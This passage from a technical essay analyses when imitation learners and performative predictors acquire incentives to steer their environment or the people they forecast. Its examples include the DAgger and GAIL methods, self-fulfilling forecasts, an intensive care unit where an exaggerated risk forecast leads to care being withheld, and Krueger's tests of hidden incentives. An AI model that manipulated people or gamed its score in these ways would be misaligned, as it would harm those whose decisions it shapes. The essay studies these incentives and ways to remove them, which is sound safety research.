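The best-known on-policy method for imitation is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced to help imitators recover from their own mistakes. They state its goal as

$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}\big[\ell(s,\pi)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $d_\pi$ is the distribution of situations that the policy $\pi$ itself produces. If $\ell$ is log loss, this is the objective that rewarded steering in the two-state example.

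The algorithm does something different from its stated goal. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the record.
2. The learner performs the task, and the expert labels every situation it reached with the action the expert would have taken.
3. The algorithm adds these labelled situations to everything gathered so far and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
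4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds, then returns the policy that does best on validation.

Each new policy trains on situations that earlier policies have already reached, and its outputs can't change those situations. Within a single round, the offline diagram therefore applies and the entropy is constant. In the two-state example, the best fit in every round gives "left" a probability of 0.5, whether the firm uses log loss or KL divergence. The policy from one round determines which situations go into the next, but training doesn't reward it for making later rounds easier.

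Ross and colleagues used DAgger to train a policy for the racing game Super Tux Kart, and after 15 rounds of training it never fell off the track. A policy trained only on the human player's laps did not improve with more data, because the laps were too similar for it to learn how to recover from mistakes.

Selecting DAgger's final policy could still introduce steering. Suppose chance variation in the samples leads one round to produce a policy that goes left 45% of the time and another to produce one that goes left 55% of the time. The two are equally far from the demonstrator. If the firm measures each policy's log loss in the situations that policy reaches, the scores are 3.21 and 2.81 bits, so the firm keeps the second policy, which goes left more often. Bengio and colleagues rule out this kind of selection for their predictor. The firm can easily avoid it by picking a policy at random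 from the sequence, since Ross and colleagues point out that their guarantee also holds for a policy picked this way.

DAgger can also reject good policies, because it fits each policy to data that other policies gathered. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) note that DAgger gives every example equal weight, even those the current policy is unlikely to encounter. They prove that, in some cases, training on ordinary demonstrations reaches the best policy as the data grow, while DAgger may settle on a worse one.

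*Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) gives a two-step example with two candidate policies. The bad policy often visits a state where the good policy would make large errors. The good policy almost never visits that state itself, but it scores worse than the bad policy on the bad policy's trajectories, so if training starts with the bad policy, every later round keeps it.

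Their remedy is to give less weight to any situation that a candidate would reach less often than the policy that gathered the data did. In the two-state example, if that policy went right half the time and a candidate would go right only 40% of the time, the candidate's losses in the right-hand state would count for 0.8 of their full value. This brings the training closer to DAgger's stated goal, but it also lets a candidate improve its score by avoiding a situation where it predicts badly, which DAgger's separate rounds had prevented.

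### Training an imitator to reach familiar situations

Other methods deliberately give the imitator control over its situations. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced one such method, known as GAIL. A second network, called the discriminator, learns to estimate whether the demonstrator or the imitator produced a given pair of situation and action. The imitator trains by reinforcement learning, with a reward for producing pairs that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's.

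Each action is credited with the discriminator's scores for later steps as well as the current one. So an imitator that ends up on an unfamiliar street can raise its reward by returning to streets the courier uses. Ho and Ermon describe each training step as moving the policy "toward expert-like regions of state-action space".

GAIL does not favour predictable states in the way that on-policy log loss does. In the two-state example, an imitator that went left 85% of the time would reach the left-hand state more often than the demonstrator does. The discriminator would learn that left-hand states are more likely to come from the imitator, and the reward for going left would fall.

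Apart from an optional bonus for random behaviour, GAIL's objective is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions, which is zero only when the imitator copies exactly. Even the best possible discriminator can then only guess at random on any state–action pair that occurs, so no action gets more reward than another. As with the KL score, the imitator has an incentive to control its environment until its copying is exact.

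In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group trained agents on recordings of people giving and following instructions in a virtual playroom. The group used behaviour cloning to copy people's actions. It argued that cloning can't train a policy to "exert active control in the environment" to reach the states that the demonstrator usually reaches, so it also used a version of GAIL to match the situations people got into.

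The control seems to account for much of the benefit. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) compared cloning with methods related to GAIL on simulated control tasks, and found that matching the demonstrator's states contributed most to those methods' better performance. It also replaced the demonstrator's states with hand-specified distributions, and trained a simulated arm to push objects so as to match them, without any demonstrations or reward function. The same training can therefore steer a system towards whatever states an engineer specifies.

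An imitator can match the demonstrator's situations without reaching them in the same way. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey of methods that learn without seeing the expert's actions, warns that matching states alone does not in general produce behaviour like the expert's. A robot that needs to be at the depot by nine could get there by a route the courier would never take.

The details of the reward can add incentives unrelated to the demonstrator. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents with variants of this method. GAIL's original reward is always positive, so an agent earns more by making an episode last longer. Another natural choice is always negative, so an agent does better by ending the episode early. In half of their tasks, an episode could end early, for example because a simulated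 robot fell over. The positive reward did much better in those tasks, but the advantage disappeared when Orsini and colleagues corrected for episode length. They concluded that much of the apparent imitation had come from the bias in the reward.

### KL divergence over whole trajectories

Ke and colleagues recommend comparing the imitator and the demonstrator over whole trajectories, which are complete sequences of situations and actions. Let $P^q$ and $P^p$ be the probabilities that the imitator and the demonstrator give to each trajectory. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's own responses. The environment responds to both of them in the same way, so those factors cancel in the ratio $P^q/P^p$, leaving

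$$\mathrm{KL}(P^q\,\|\,P^p)=\sum_t\sum_s d_q^t(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

This is the KL divergence from imitator to demonstrator, often called reverse KL because it swaps the usual order of the two distributions. It sums over the situations the imitator reaches. Exact copying brings it to zero, so a perfect copier has no incentive to steer.

The divergence in the opposite order, $\mathrm{KL}(P^p\,\|\,P^q)$, is a sum over the situations the demonstrator encounters. Ke and colleagues show that minimising it is the same as behaviour cloning with log loss. Offline cloning therefore also compares whole trajectories, but the imitator can't improve its score by changing which situations it reaches.

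Reverse KL does give that credit when copying is imperfect. If the imitator has an unavoidable reverse KL of $r$ bits in the right-hand state, its best probability for "left" is $1/(1+2^{-r})$. For small $r$, this is again about $0.5+0.17r$. The table compares the four scores on the two-state example, with each one-bit error measured in the score's own direction:

| Score | Whose situations count | Best probability of "left" with exact copying possible | Best probability of "left" with a 1-bit error on the right |
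|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | Demonstrator's | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Log loss | Imitator's | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| KL from demonstrator to imitator | Imitator's | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| KL from imitator to demonstrator | Imitator's | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Ke and colleagues see this selectiveness as an advantage. In their example, an expert driver passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. An imitator that can represent only one central steering angle, with some spread around it, may average the two and crash. Under reverse KL, it consistently chooses one side, where the expert also sometimes passes.

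The same selectiveness can improve an imitator's score without making it a better imitator. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a language model that lowered its reverse KL by narrowing its range of outputs, without learning the reasoning of the model it was meant to copy.

Reverse KL puts stricter limits than on-policy log loss on how the imitator can steer its environment. If $V(a)$ is now the reverse KL still to come after action $a$, in bits, the best policy makes $q(a)$ proportional to $p(a)\,2^{-V(a)}$. An action that the demonstrator never takes has zero probability, because taking it would make the divergence infinite. The robot would not park across the road if the courier never did, no matter how much parking there would reduce the later divergence.

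But the robot could do something rare much more often than the courier does. The courier props a gate open one day in ten. If that let the robot avoid 5 bits of later divergence, its best policy under reverse KL would be to prop the gate open on 78% of days.

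## What if the imitator's outputs change the demonstrator?

On-policy training changed which situations the imitator met, but not the courier's probabilities in each situation. Her probabilities could also change while the situation stays the same. The firm might post the imitator's forecast on the depot wall each morning, where she reads it before setting off, so the forecast affects the turns it is scored against. Or she might ride alongside the robot for a year and pick up some of its habits, so the demonstrator herself changes and those habits appear in the next file of her turns.

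### The new arrow

When the courier reads the forecast, the causal diagram needs an arrow from the prediction to her turn, which creates a second path to the score:

$$Q \to A \to U$$

The theorem in *Agent Incentives* therefore no longer rules out an instrumental control incentive over what she does.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions "performative" if they influence what they predict. For example, traffic forecasts change traffic, and a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

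People can shift towards a prediction even when it isn't based on anything about them. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which people repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two while an AI system predicted their choice. The system's accuracy rose over the task when it always predicted "two", because people's choices changed, but stayed about the same when it always predicted "one". In Newcomb's problem, the standard version of this choice, the prediction also determines how much money is in one of the boxes, so some of the change may have been a response to the payoffs.

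### A worked example

Suppose a new courier has no settled habits and takes her cue from the wall. If the imitator announces a probability $p$ that she will go left, she goes left with probability

$$f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p$$

The expected log loss is then $-f(p)\log_2 p-(1-f(p))\log_2(1-p)$. This is still the sum of the entropy of her turn and the KL divergence, but the announcement now affects both terms.

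| Announced probability of "left" | Probability that she goes left | Entropy (bits) | KL divergence (bits) | Expected log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.47 | infinite | infinite |

The only accurate announcement is 0.5, which gives a loss of 1 bit. The loss is lowest at about 0.96, where the forecast is wrong by nine percentage points but the courier is much easier to predict. An announcement of 0.04 does equally well by sending her to the right. Even a small move from 0.5 in either direction lowers the loss.

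The formal test confirms the incentive. If the imitator announces 0.96 but the courier behaves as she would have after hearing 0.5, the expected loss rises from 0.66 bits to about 2.4 bits.

### Stable and optimal predictors

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a predictor can be the best available. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of a model, $\ell(z;\theta)$ its loss on an example $z$, and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ the distribution of examples that arises once people respond to that model. A model is performatively optimal if

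$$\theta_{\mathrm{PO}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

and performatively stable if

$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

In the first definition, changing the model also changes the examples, so a model scores better if it makes people more predictable. In the second, the examples are those that result from using the stable model, and they stay fixed while we compare it with alternatives. For the new courier, the stable announcement is 0.5 and the optimal ones are about 0.96 and 0.04.

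Repeated retraining leads to the stable announcement. Suppose the firm first posts 0.9. The courier goes left on 82% of mornings, so a fresh imitator trained on those mornings announces 0.82. She then goes left on 75.6% of mornings. Each round closes a fifth of the remaining gap to the stable announcement, and after ten rounds the announcement is about 0.54. As with DAgger, the offline diagram applies within each round.

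Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model if people respond weakly enough, with $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the most that the distribution of examples can shift per unit change in the parameters, $\gamma$ is a minimum curvature of the loss, and $\beta$ limits how fast the loss's gradient can change. They also show that stable and optimal models lie within $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ of each other, where $L$ limits how fast the loss can change with the example. So a model that ignores its own influence is close to the one with the lowest loss when that influence is slight.

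When people's response to a prediction changes abruptly at a threshold, there may be no stable prediction. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A forecast of 90% leads to extra care, which lowers the risk to 20%, but after a forecast of 20% the patients get no extra care and the risk is 90% again. Retraining therefore swings the forecast back and forth across the threshold. The forecast with the lowest expected loss is exactly 70%, at which the patients get no extra care and die at the 90% rate. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that such jumps are common in practice, because decision-makers often act when a prediction crosses a threshold.

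There can also be several stable predictions. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers consult the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money, and in the paper's model a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be accurate. Retraining moves any first forecast below 60% to 10% and any above 60% to 90%. Accurate forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected log loss, 0.47 bits, so log loss does not favor the forecast under which the bank probably survives.

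A stable predictor can therefore strongly influence people while its predictions look very accurate. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to construct predictors that shape the data and still make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes. Comparing forecasts with outcomes will not show what would have happened under a different forecast.

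### Influence through later demonstrations

Influence that builds up over a year gives less reason to expect an incentive than a posted forecast does. Suppose the courier picks up the robot's habits, and the firm trains a second imitator on that year's turns. The second imitator cannot change data that has already been recorded. The first has finished training, so it gets no credit for having made her easier to predict. The first imitator's outputs can affect how it is scored only if the firm treats successive versions as one policy, or keeps the version whose successors score best.

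But the courier still changes, and each new imitator copies the changed version of her. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies this kind of loop, in which developers retrain a generative model on the outputs users select, while those outputs change what users like.

Language models can also affect what they are predicting within a single conversation. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) trains an assistant to predict how a user will reply to its drafts, by minimising log loss. The user sees only one draft, so a simulated user supplies the replies to the drafts that the assistant discarded. A draft that left the user nothing to say except "fine" would make the reply very easy to predict. The log loss does not reward the assistant for writing such drafts as long as training takes each draft as given and adjusts only the prediction. If the same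 loss were also used to train the choice of draft, the assistant would have an incentive to write drafts that make the user's replies more predictable.

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists self-fulfilling forecasts among the problems that need more research, and predicts that AI forecasts will influence society more as they become more accurate.

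### How inaccurate is the best forecast?

For a choice between two actions, setting the derivative of the expected log loss to zero gives the error of the best announcement:

$$p-f(p)=f'(p)\;p(1-p)\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The error equals the slope of the courier's response, $f'(p)$, times $p(1-p)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the announced probability. The second factor never exceeds 0.224, so with a slope of 0.8 the error is at most 18 percentage points. In the example it is 9.

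The error shrinks quickly as the imitator's influence weakens. Suppose the original courier, who goes left on 80% of mornings, also starts reading the wall but barely reacts, so that $f(p)=0.72+0.1p$. The imitator minimizes its expected log loss by announcing 82.5%, and she then goes left on 80.25% of mornings. This lowers the loss by less than 0.003 bits compared with announcing 80%.

Oesterheld and colleagues study this for strictly proper scoring rules, such as log loss, under which reporting the true probabilities is the only best choice when reports have no influence. When reports do have influence, a response function describes how the true probabilities depend on the forecast. They prove that for every such rule and every forecast short of certainty, some response function makes that forecast the only accurate one but gives another forecast a better score. They also show that accurate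 forecasts are not normally optimal. If the response function is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, then with probability one, no accurate forecast that gives every outcome a positive probability is optimal.

The accurate forecast can be optimal only by coincidence. If the new courier's response had a slope of 0.5 or less and the accurate forecast were exactly 0.5, announcing 0.5 would be optimal, because the right-hand side of the formula is zero there.

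Oesterheld and colleagues construct scoring rules for two outcomes that bring the optimal forecast as close to the truth as desired, given a limit on the slope. No proper scoring rule can do this for three or more outcomes. Even with two, the rules penalize mistakes very unevenly. To keep the error under 0.7 percentage points with a slope of 0.8, their rule would penalize a small mistake near a probability of two-thirds about 12,000 times as heavily as the same mistake near one half. They prove that this unevenness grows exponentially for any rule with such a guarantee. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids it in a model with two outcomes and audits.

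Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations with five outcomes and a squared-error score. They generated 1,000 random linear responses and found the best forecast for 948 of them. The error, measured as the straight-line distance between the five announced probabilities and the five resulting ones, had a mean of 0.100 and a median of 0.076. The average distance from the optimal forecast to the accurate one was larger, at 0.152, because the outcome probabilities shift with the forecast. The error correlated only moderately with the strength of the influence (0.31) and somewhat more with the accurate forecast's distance from equal odds (0.41). These are toy models, and nobody knows how closely real readers resemble random linear functions.

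Several ways of learning end at accurate forecasts. In each, the learner adjusts its forecast while treating the resulting outcome probabilities as given. Repeated retraining reaches an accurate forecast, as does taking small steps towards a better fit on the latest outcomes, provided the forecast's influence on the outcome is weak enough. If a forecaster learns without regret, meaning that its average shortfall against the best forecasts for the same outcomes goes to zero, its average error also goes to zero. In a prediction market of small traders, the equilibrium price is close to an accurate forecast because no single trader can gain much by moving the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the choice among several accurate forecasts then depends on accidents such as the starting point, not on which has the lowest entropy. These results don't settle whether ordinary training stays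 within this group.

### Scoring only forecasts that nobody reads

One remedy cuts the new arrow on the occasions that count. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual oracle", where an oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. It works like this:

1. The system produces its answer.
2. With some small probability, an erasure event $E$ occurs. Nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic process waits for the outcome, scores the answer against it and gives the system that score as its reward.
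3. Otherwise the system gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

The reward is $I_E\,S(F,o)$, where $o$ is the answer, $F$ is the outcome, $S$ is a proper scoring rule and $I_E$ is 1 if an erasure $E$ occurs and 0 if not. Since nobody reads the answer when $E$ occurs, the answer can't affect any outcome that is scored. The best answer is therefore $\mathbb{E}(F\mid E)$, the expected outcome if nobody reads it. Everitt and colleagues draw this as two copies of the world. People read the answer in one copy and the score comes from the other, so no path runs from the answer through the world to the score.

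Suppose the new courier would go left 70% of the time if the wall were blank. The counterfactual imitator announces 0.7, and she then goes left with probability 0.66. The imitator no longer chooses its forecast to steer her toward a better score, but the forecast is slightly inaccurate.

Armstrong and O'Rorke show this drawback in an experiment with 26 fictional companies. A small neural network predicted each company's profit and learned only from erased episodes. When investors read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts, but not on the ones investors read. For example, a company that would have earned 6 without a forecast earned 7.8 when investors read a forecast of 6.

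This kind of inaccuracy is useful for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that when we ask about future risks, we want predictions that negate themselves. When a forecast describes what would happen if nobody read it, readers can learn what to prevent.

The design works only if the system is unable to interfere with the automatic scoring. The question must also have an answer that a program can check, and somebody has to arrange for the check. For example, asking whether a treatment works yields useful answers only if doctors actually try the treatment when an erasure occurs. Users also must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

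Erasures also reduce the training data. If one answer in a hundred is erased, the system learns only from that answer, and users don't get to see it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids real erasures by including them only in the world model the system uses for planning, but the answers are then only as good as that model. An imitator trained on data from before its release gets the same protection without erasures, because nobody in the data had read its forecasts.

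Armstrong and O'Rorke also propose limiting the system to a short list of safe answers. This restricts what the system can do but doesn't remove the incentive. If the imitator could announce only probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, log loss would be lowest at the two ends of the range.

### Scoring the error alone

As in on-policy training, leaving the entropy out of the score would remove the reward for making the demonstrator predictable. In the example, the KL divergence is zero only when the imitator announces 0.5. This divergence is hard to measure because the courier makes just one turn a morning.

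Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, solve this for squared error by repetition. Suppose the firm posts the same forecast $p$ on $n$ similar mornings and the courier goes left on a fraction $\bar a$ of them. The score is

$$(\bar a-p)^2-\frac{\bar a(1-\bar a)}{n-1}$$

The second term removes, on average, the part of the gap that is due to chance. The expected score is then $(f(p)-p)^2$, the squared error of the forecast, and lower is better. Two mornings are enough to make accuracy the best strategy, although the score on any one pair of mornings is very noisy. The method requires the courier to respond the same way each time. If several forecasts would prove accurate, the method treats them as equally good, including those that lead to a bank run.

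### Setting predictors against each other

Competition can remove the entropy without any need to estimate it. Give two imitators the same question, and pay each one its own log score minus the other's. Both face the same courier, so the entropy of her turn appears in both scores and cancels. The first imitator's expected payoff is

$$\mathrm{KL}(f\,\|\,p_2)-\mathrm{KL}(f\,\|\,p_1)$$

where $f$ stands for her probabilities after she has heard from both. Making her more predictable helps both equally, so neither gets ahead by doing it.

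Suppose the new courier responds to the average of the two announcements. If both are 0.5, neither announcer can gain by changing. If both were 0.96 and one announcer dropped to 0.90, it would beat the other by about 0.13 bits, because its announcement would be closer to what the courier then does.

Hudson develops this idea for people who use forecasts to choose between actions. The predictors forecast what would happen under each action, and the decision-maker then picks one. Conditioning on the action is meant to make the forecast harmless, since the forecast affects the outcome only through the choice of action. Boeken and colleagues prove that accurate forecasts exist when the conditioning variable blocks every path from forecast to outcome. But under an ordinary score, a single predictor can still steer the choice. If traffic on one road is hard to predict, the predictor can forecast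 a terrible jam there. The drivers then take the other road, so nobody finds out that the forecast was false.

The same strategy works in an intensive care unit. A lone predictor scores best by predicting that patients have a 90% risk of death without extra care and an even higher risk with it. The unit then withholds the care, and the 90% forecast proves accurate. Extra care would have cut the risk to 20%, but the outcomes would have been harder to predict.

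Exaggerating a risk fails when two predictors compete. In Hudson's scheme, the decision-maker considers only the most favourable forecast for each action. If one predictor exaggerates the risk of extra care, the other can report 20%. The unit then provides the care, and the exaggerating predictor loses heavily. Hudson proves that with two or more predictors, every equilibrium leads to the action the decision-maker would prefer if they knew the truth, and every predictor is accurate about that action. Among scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and predictors alike, only zero-sum rules of this form can achieve that result.

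The proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities and that they reach an equilibrium. The decision-maker must also describe the actions in enough detail. In Hudson's example, a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, so the predictors can still influence what the diner orders. The conditional method is harder to apply to a courier who reads the forecast herself, because no separate action comes between the forecast and her turn.

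Forecasts about actions that nobody takes can still be false in equilibrium. The decision-maker can correct these forecasts by sometimes choosing at random, but only for actions they are willing to risk taking.

Hudson tested the method with neural networks that had eight actions and eight outcomes to predict. The training deliberately gave the networks credit for their influence on the decision. Accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's results both kept rising with competition. Without it, accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. In a second experiment, on networks that had already learned to manipulate, competition between two slightly different predictions from the same network reduced the manipulation faster than training that simply gave no credit for influence.

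## Would training find a steering policy if one scored better?

An announcement of 0.96 had the lowest expected loss for the new courier who takes her cue from the wall. Whether an imitator learns to announce this depends on the learning algorithm as well as the score. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, settles at 0.5. Other common procedures, such as training several models and keeping the one that scores best, can favour announcements closer to 0.96.

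### Incentives that a learner doesn't follow

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish what would improve a score from what a learner would learn to do. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the score. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. It may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because the network is too small, the training too short or the run unlucky.

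In these terms, an offline imitator's incentive to steer is absent. The incentive is present, though it may be hidden, when the firm uses on-policy log loss or posts its forecasts on the wall. A common example of a hidden incentive involves the test set used to measure a finished model. Any model would score better if it memorised the test answers, but developers hide that incentive by keeping the answers out of training.

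Krueger and colleagues use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for any change in a learner's data that its behaviour causes. The shift can change how often each situation comes up, as happened when the robot started driving, or the right answer within a situation, as happened with the forecast on the wall. Such shifts can be useful. For example, a good collision alarm makes its predictions false because drivers brake when they hear it.

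### What gradient descent gives credit for

Gradient descent calculates how a small change to each parameter would alter the loss on the latest examples, then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it. For an announced probability $p$ of "left", the slope of the expected log loss, in nats, has two parts:

$$\frac{dL}{dp}=\underbrace{\frac{p-f(p)}{p(1-p)}}_{\text{fit to her turns}}+\underbrace{f'(p)\,\ln\frac{1-p}{p}}_{\text{effect on her turns}}$$

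The training program has a record of what the courier did that morning. It calculates how a different announcement would have changed the loss on that turn, but it treats the turn as fixed. Averaged over many mornings, this gives only the first part of the slope.

The two parts of the slope can have opposite signs. At an announcement of 0.9, the first part is +0.89 and the second is −1.76. The full slope is therefore −0.87, so a higher announcement would lower the expected loss. But gradient descent follows only the first part, so it lowers the announcement until it reaches 0.5, where the forecast matches what she does.

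The same thing happens in the two-state example, where going right added 4 bits to the second prediction's loss. If the program adjusts each prediction only to fit the demonstrator's answer at that step, the first prediction settles at 0.5. The program calculates no slope connecting the 4 bits to the first prediction, because that prediction affects them only through a randomly sampled turn and a real street. Reinforcement learning can supply the missing slope by scoring each sampled turn on all the losses that follow it. The first prediction would then move towards 0.85.

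Trial and error also captures the missing part. Suppose the firm posts 0.90 for one year and 0.96 for the next, and the average loss is lower in the second year. The firm compares the two and keeps 0.96. This comparison includes every effect of the announcement, even those nobody wrote into the loss formula. If some parameter settings corrupted the computer memory that holds the loss, trial and error could favour them for that reason. Gradient descent differentiates the formula, which has no term for corrupted memory.

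The blog post *Predictors as Agents* first argued that ordinary predictive training would lead to steering, but its author later retracted the argument. The post imagines a predictor in an AI lab whose staff read its forecasts. If it forecasts that Alice will denounce Bob, Bob spreads rumours about her, and she denounces him. If it forecasts that she will support him, he makes peace with her, and she supports him. According to the retracted argument, the predictor would make whichever forecast led to the more predictable future.

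The retraction considers a predictor that gives one self-fulfilling future a probability of 70% and the other 30%. The two futures then happen at those rates, so the forecast already matches the data and training doesn't change it. Suppose the 70% future is a denunciation that leaves 4 bits of uncertainty about what happens next, and the other is a reconciliation that leaves none. The total loss is then 3.68 bits, while always forecasting reconciliation would bring it to zero. Gradient descent still doesn't move the predictor towards reconciliation, and only improves its predictions within each future.

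The proportions could still drift. The author expects them to end up reflecting the network's learning bias, with simpler futures getting more weight. The drift could look like steering if simple futures were also easy to predict, but the later gain in accuracy would not have caused it.

### When a network looks ahead

One objection is that a network trained only to predict the next word may learn to look much further ahead. Knowing what kind of story it is reading and where the plot is going helps it predict the next word. A network that compares possible continuations might assign a word a lower probability because the text after it would be hard to predict.

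The two-state example shows how this could go wrong. Going left and then taking the action that is certain to follow has a probability of 0.5. Going right and then taking any particular one of the 16 possible actions has a probability of about 0.03. A network that compared single sequences would strongly favour left. The correct calculation adds the probabilities of all 16 sequences that begin with going right, which gives 0.5, the same as for left.

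Engineers can introduce the same bias when they use a model. A program that searches for the most probable two-step sequence will always go left, even if the model's probabilities are perfect, while one that samples one step at a time will go left half the time. The search therefore steers towards predictable states, although nothing in training rewarded steering.

A network could also make this mistake when reasoning about its own effects. Suppose it has learned that posting a certain forecast causes an unlikely event. It should raise its probability for the event. If it instead lowers its probability for the forecast, it is choosing its output partly for its consequences. People make a similar mistake when they reject a claim because its implications seem too strange.

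This reply describes a possible error, which training on a fixed dataset tends to remove. If a network gives "right" a lower probability because of what follows it, its loss on the first turn goes up, so gradient descent works to reduce the error. But this correction works only in situations like those in the dataset. The gradient argument therefore holds for what training rewards, but it doesn't guarantee what a network will do in new situations.

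### Tests of hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues built two tests in 2020 to find out which learning algorithms reveal an incentive to steer. A learner can do well on each test either in the intended way or by changing later data, and it fails if it changes the data. The tests are so simple that a learner should have no trouble pursuing any incentive its algorithm reveals.

The first test is a prediction problem with no inputs. At each step, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and its loss is the squared error. The best prediction for each is therefore zero, but predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes the randomness from the other at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds 0.25 to the expected loss now and removes the other number's variance from the next step's loss, so steering lowers the total expected loss whenever that variance is above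 0.25.

The second test uses reinforcement learning. An agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting raises the current round's reward by half a point but lowers the next round's by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages zero, and one that always defects averages −1/2. Krueger and colleagues set the agent's discount rate to zero, so that training counted only the current reward. An agent that really ignores the future should defect, so cooperating counts as failure.

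With plain training, the learners passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. After a set number of steps, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth of the learners with copies from the best-scoring fifth and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. They did not change the loss or the rewards, but with large populations the learners often failed.

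The failures come from selection. A learner that happens to predict above 0.5 makes its own next step easier, and if its score is measured at that step, it is likely to be copied. Failure was more common in larger populations, which contain more such learners, and with shorter intervals between rounds of copying, which give selection more chances to act.

The same would happen to a firm with several depots. Suppose three imitators post forecasts of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 to three similar new couriers. The third has the lowest average loss, so the firm copies it to every depot. Ordinary retraining then pulls its forecast back towards 0.5, a little each round. Steering is much more likely to survive if the firm selects after every round than if it waits ten rounds.

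Population-based training failed the second test even when agents were copied after every step, so a longer time horizon can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also responds to a correlation between an agent's current policy and its previous move. A steady cooperator usually cooperated in the last round too, so it earns 0, while a steady defector earns −1/2. Copying the higher scorer therefore spreads cooperation.

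To test the two explanations separately, one experiment replaced population-based training with an outer learner that adjusted the agent to maximise its total reward over one or more steps. Agents cooperated only when that total covered more than one step, which supports the explanation based on time horizon.

For the second explanation, they used Q-learning with no outer loop and a discount rate of zero. The agent kept an average of the rewards it received after each move. It chose a random move a tenth of the time and otherwise chose the move with the higher average. While it kept defecting, most of its defections followed other defections and earned −1/2. This could pull the average for defecting down to about the average for cooperating, even though defecting always earned more in the current round.

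Q-learning failed in three of the first five runs, with the agent cooperating about 80–90% of the time. Over 30 runs, including those five, it failed in ten. Some runs still failed after 50,000 steps instead of the original 3,000. But these failures occurred only when the agent started in a state of cooperation with one invented memory of a punished defection. Without that start, the agent always learned to defect.

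### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again with a method they call context swapping. They made several copies of the environment and moved the learners between them at every step. A learner that made its environment easier then left the benefit to the next learner, so it was no more likely to be copied itself.

Context swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of plain training, and no Q-learning agent ended up cooperating most of the time. It worked less well with only ten learners and copying after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

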